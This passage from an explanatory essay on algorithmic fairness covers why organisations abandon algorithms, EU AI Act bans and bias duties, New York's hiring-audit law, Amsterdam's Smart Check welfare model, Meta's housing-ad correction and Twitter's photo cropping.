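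Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm chose to do it themselves. Courts forced some others to, but the cases took years and a lot of work. In Idaho, lawyers represented people after the state cut their home care, and spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

"Death" is the least accurate of the six names. After Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling predictions elsewhere. Most organisations also let the algorithm's old decisions stand. Employers, for instance, didn't review the CVs their software had rejected. British exam boards were an exception and replaced all the grades an algorithm had assigned.

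Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments and companies use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot's users can see its mistakes, but a family under investigation may never learn that a score was used. Campaigns therefore seem to work most slowly for the people least able to protect themselves.

### How often ethics is the reason

Campaigns are public, so they give a misleading picture of why projects stop. Chappidi and Singh compared two sets of cases. The first came from a database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving algorithms, where they found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. The second came from a survey of people who work on AI. Its 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't.

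| | Incident database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 17 |
| Ethical concerns played a part | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise played a part | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

In the database, 77 of the 91 organisations stopped after they had put the system into use. Bias or discrimination was a concern in 41 cases and privacy or security in 41, with some cases involving both. In the survey, most of the problems arose before deployment. All three projects with ethical concerns were among the 12 that stopped, so ethics played a part in only a quarter of those cases. Difficulties in development, such as poor data or inadequate performance, were the most common factor, affecting 14 of the 17 projects.

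These figures don't establish that organisations care about ethics only after the public finds out. The database exists to record harms, so ethical concerns would be common in it, and companies rarely announce that they dropped a project because nobody could label the data. The survey was small and its respondents were volunteers. Organisations' public explanations may also be incomplete. Critics said Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, spread misinformation, but the university's statement about taking it down mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh.

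Still, the survey suggests that practical questions can stop a doubtful project early. One team abandoned software for identifying high-risk labour operations while still defining the problem, partly because it couldn't easily establish which fishing vessels had broken the rules. Another trained its models before realising that a colleague's favourite method wasn't scientifically sound. Few respondents described any formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Toolkits for responsible AI rarely help with that decision, since most are written as if the organisation has already decided to go ahead.

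Some of the abandoned projects will probably return. Several respondents said their organisations might try again with more staff or time, and others had found it cheaper to buy a similar product from a supplier.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some systems and requires the providers of others to look for bias. The original eight bans, in Article 5, have applied since February 2025, and several correspond to the arguments above. The ban on social scoring is an objection to a system's aim, and the restrictions on police use of live facial recognition in public places limit the power of a system's owner. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, partly because lawmakers doubted its scientific basis.

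The bans are narrower than their names suggest. The Act forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, so a system that supports an officer's assessment of known facts can remain legal. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, like PredPol's, because they aren't predictions about a person.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban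 Takes Effect Today*.

Even these bans allow technical fixes for some systems. A provider can't sell a system intended to make such images, but it can sell a general image generator if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against that use, such as filters or training the model to refuse. The amendment also lets providers develop the underlying technical capability. Johnson and colleagues noticed the same limit in the policies they examined, which all banned using an algorithm but not developing it.

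### Duties to look for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act takes the other approach. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers must examine their data for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They must also state what they assume the data measure, which might lead a careful provider to notice that it was using the cost of care to measure illness.

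But the duty doesn't apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will supervise providers. A company that puts a particular model of a system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2028 that nobody had examined under Article 10.

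The amendment did remove one obstacle to measuring bias. Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, the article permits this processing but does not require it.

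New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The invented hiring model, which selected women half as often as men, would have a ratio of 0.5 for women. The law would require the company to publish that ratio but not to change the model, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

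Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has ignored it.

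Enforcement hasn't resolved this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

A ban is easier to check than an audit requirement, because an inspector only has to establish that a forbidden system is in use. But lawmakers have to agree in advance that no version of the system is acceptable, so bans suit objections to a system's aim or to its owner's power. An audit suits a system that people are willing to keep if it works fairly. Neither Article 10 nor Local Law 144 requires anyone to compare the software with the process it replaces, so an employer can comply with both and still not know whether its recruiters would have chosen better without it.

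## What happened when organisations tried these remedies?

Organisations rarely let outsiders examine the systems they use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI systems used by public bodies. Amsterdam is an exception. In 2023 the city gave journalists the code of a model for screening welfare applications, and it later ran the journalists' tests on its data. The city had consulted the people affected, corrected the training data and finally abandoned the model, so its records cover several remedies.

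### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city official supplied for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's initial check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

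The technical details come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model calculates each feature's contribution separately and then adds them up, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 features, including a person's earlier benefits, assets and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

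The label didn't lead to automatic rejection. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee first checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so two employees could have disagreed about the same file.

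### Which errors to equalise

These are the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with sound applications (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

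The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests bias against Dutch people. As in the COMPAS dispute, the city couldn't equalise all the measures at once. It chose the second row, which it called the false positive share, because an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It thought the last row focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

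The drawback of this choice is that the measure divides mistakes by the whole group, so people with sound applications run a higher risk of being wrongly flagged in a group where fewer applications are sound. Going by the table, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others deserved investigation. If the city had cut the second figure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70 per cent, the same as for Dutch ones, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch people whose applications were sound, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch. Someone who had filled in the form correctly would probably care more about the third row.

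### Who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the model disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and the city would process everyone's data to find them. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the public had no democratic control over such algorithms.

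In response to the consultation, the developers removed age and cut the number of variables, but they still went ahead with the system. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the system, and he may well be right. The council's objection about proportionality didn't depend on how evenly the model treated people, so no correction for bias could have answered it.

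Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also made the more technical objection that correcting for nationality might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. Elected councillors had little chance to discuss any of this, because the city told them about the project only in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot.

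### A successful correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

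The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Bias reversal may explain this contrast. Rambachan and Roth showed how it can lead a model to favour the group that past decision-makers treated harshly. If caseworkers had sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of the Dutch cases in the training data would have turned out to be sound, and the model would have learned to underestimate how often Dutch applications had problems. Checking this explanation would require individual records from the old investigations.

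The analysts then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases did not, and less weight to everyone else. In testing, the new model had almost the same false positive share for both groups. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

Lighthouse Reports found that the correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. The city hadn't looked at parenthood, and it hadn't tried to correct the difference between men and women, which remained.

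### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than those without Dutch nationality. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and found problems at about the same rate as caseworkers.

The sources give different dates for the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article gives March 2023 as the planned start. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the pilot from April to August, the Algorithm Register from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The register also lists September 2023 as the algorithm's end date. The pilot therefore took place in the spring and summer of 2023, but its exact length and the period covered by the published results are uncertain.

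The accounts also disagree about performance. The evaluation on the city's platform appears more favourable, with fewer false positives than under the old method and an "inconclusive" analysis of bias. That is hard to reconcile with more investigations and an unchanged success rate, unless the evaluators counted different things. It is also unclear what they compared. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, so there was no simultaneous comparison.

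In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives autumn 2024, which looks like a mistake.) De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model, but they couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

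### Why the bias changed direction

The threshold is the best explanation for the extra investigations. Suppose half the training cases deserved investigation, 7 per cent of real applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means the odds that a case deserves investigation are 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. For real applicants, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives about 0.10, or a 9 per cent chance. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7 per cent is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may not be the true share, but the threshold was almost certainly too low.

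Raising it would have been easy and would have spared people in every group, though there is no particular reason to think it would have reversed the gaps again.

Over-correction could explain the result for nationality. The analysts had chosen weights that closed a gap in older data. If the gap was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the same weights could have reversed it. Over-correction doesn't explain the result for sex, because the weights weren't based on sex. The reweighted model also still wrongly flagged men more often in tests on the older applications, and began to disadvantage women only in the pilot.

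Something else must therefore have changed, possibly the applicants. The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and people who applied a year later may have differed in income, housing or family circumstances. The labels may also have changed. An application counted as "wrongly flagged" if an employee reviewed it and disagreed with the model. If the employees in the pilot judged women's applications more leniently than the experts in the first test had, the measured bias would have shifted even if the model treated everyone as before.

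Chance could also have affected the pilot's results. In an invented example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 per cent lower to 62 per cent higher. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the interval would run from 2 to 47 per cent higher, which barely excludes equal rates. A pilot of this size could therefore easily miss a real bias or suggest one that didn't exist. The apparent success of the reweighting may also have been partly luck.

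I think the threshold caused most of the extra investigations and that over-correction probably contributed to the reversal for nationality. The evidence for any explanation of the reversal for sex is weak.

The released data can't settle the matter. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run and received only totals for eight characteristics, such as gender, Western citizenship and full-time parenthood. Nobody can use those totals to check de Zwart's worry about migrant women, or to compare the applicants of 2021 with those of 2023 feature by feature. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those it had published.

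Mistakes that the model missed are even harder to count. Applications it didn't flag went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them to investigators. If the staff overlooked an error, the records would probably show a correct decision. The city could have learned more by having experts reinvestigate a random sample of all applications without knowing the model's scores.

### Back to the caseworkers

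When the city cancelled Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that people treated this return as if it weren't a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so, but she didn't think this justified the algorithm.

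Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. A draft letter from the city to councillors, apparently from spring 2024, describes existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and nobody asks applicants about their religion or origin. These may help, but the letter includes no measurements of their effect. It reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 mention discrimination in their description, but this is weak evidence of fairness because individual applicants can rarely see a disparity.

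Amsterdam had changed the model's features and reweighted its training data, and it measured the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. But it kept the target, which was whether an application deserved suspicion. According to the draft letter, Dutch law counts any failure to report required information as fraud, even an innocent mistake. The city planned to reduce fines and to distinguish mistakes from deliberate abuse more carefully, which would help people regardless of how their files were selected. De Zwart suggested a different target, with an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

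### Meta's housing ads

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, corrected its advertising system at the stage where a model's predictions become decisions. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company for discrimination in housing advertising and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, and stopped offering one of its audience-selection tools for housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It also agreed to change how it chose who would see these ads.

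Meta's software favours people it predicts are likely to respond to an ad, so an ad aimed at a mixed audience can still reach mostly one group. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), all of whom worked at Meta, describe the company's remedy, the Variance Reduction System, in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

For each ad, the system compares two mixes of people. The eligible mix describes the audience the advertiser chose, and counts people more heavily if they see more ads. The delivery mix describes the people to whom Meta has actually shown this ad. The difference is

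variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivery share|

If the eligible mix is half men and half women, but 40 per cent of showings go to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10 per cent. A tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

The system moves them by changing bids. Whenever a space for an ad opens up, ads compete for it in an auction:

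total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality bid

Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser's bid of 2 and a quality bid of 1, and its strongest rival has a total of 3.4. The housing ad loses with a total of 3 if the multiplier on the advertiser's bid is 1, but wins with 3.6 if the multiplier is 1.3. A controller, trained through rewards for reducing variance, raises or lowers the bid. It uses the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but does not receive the user's race or gender. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

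In a two-week live test, the version that could both raise and lower bids cut the number of ads with a variance above 10 per cent by 76 per cent for gender and 54 per cent for estimated race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54 and 30 per cent. In simulations, the reductions for the version that could do both were larger, at 92 and 68 per cent. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to a simulator that imitated the auction imperfectly.

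The Justice Department and Meta then agreed on targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. Of the ads shown at least 1,000 times, 81 per cent had to have a variance by estimated race of no more than 10 per cent. An outside reviewer checked compliance, but Meta paid the reviewer and supplied the totals that the reviewer checked.

### Equal shares of a smaller audience

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of ads, each with a budget of $20 for a day, and switched the correction on for one ad in each pair by declaring it a housing ad. (The ads were really for things like golf, hair products and universities, because the rules forbid leaving a real housing ad undeclared.)

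Without the correction, variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 relevant pairs. With it, variance was below 10 per cent in every pair and below 5 per cent in 15. However, the researchers had to guess Meta's eligible mix from the average delivery of the corrected ads. This almost guarantees that the corrected ads look close to the target, so the test is better evidence that delivery changed than that it reached the right mix.

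The correction also reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by an average of 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, which is an example of levelling down in a working product. Advertisers couldn't see these effects because Meta doesn't tell them when the system changes their bids.

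The settlement's measures allow such results. They count how often an ad is shown rather than how many people see it, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many times it is shown. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19 per cent of ads accounted for 79 per cent of showings. Meta could therefore meet the 81 per cent target while leaving most showings uncorrected, although the researchers found no evidence that it did.

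Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without any correction. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the results suggest that the legal targets mattered.

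Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among black women, black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each. This usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes. The extra cost to advertisers therefore came from Meta's design and wasn't necessary for fairness.

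Both methods leave in place the predictions that skew the audience. The uncorrected ad in each pair shows that the disparity would return if the correction were turned off, so by that test Meta treated a symptom. The correction still changed who saw real housing ads across the United States, and Meta could make it without first finding out why the predictions differed between groups.

### Twitter's cropped photographs

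Twitter changed how it used a model rather than what the model predicted. Since 2018 it had cropped photographs in people's feeds using a model trained on records of eye movements to predict where viewers would look first. In autumn 2020 users posted pictures in which the crop seemed to favour white faces over black ones.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, who worked at Twitter, tested the company's image-cropping model. They joined photographs of two people from different groups and recorded whom the model favoured. It departed from demographic parity by 8 per cent in favour of women over men and by 4 per cent in favour of white people over black people. They traced part of the disparity to the rule that turned the model's predictions into crops. The software centred each crop on the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference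 in score between two faces could decide which one was cut out.

Engineers could have softened that rule or retrained the model. The researchers argued that equal rates across groups wouldn't be enough, since a crop could still demean someone. They also argued that people should decide how to present their own pictures. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, so users could see beforehand how a picture would appear. Unusually long or wide pictures could still be cropped.

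The model itself was still biased. That summer Twitter published the code and offered prizes for finding further faults, and the winning entry showed that the model favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. By then this mattered much less to users, because the model no longer chose the crop for most of their photographs. Twitter could easily stop using the prediction because a phone can display the whole picture. Amsterdam could not do the same, because as long as the city investigates only some welfare applications, somebody has to choose which ones.
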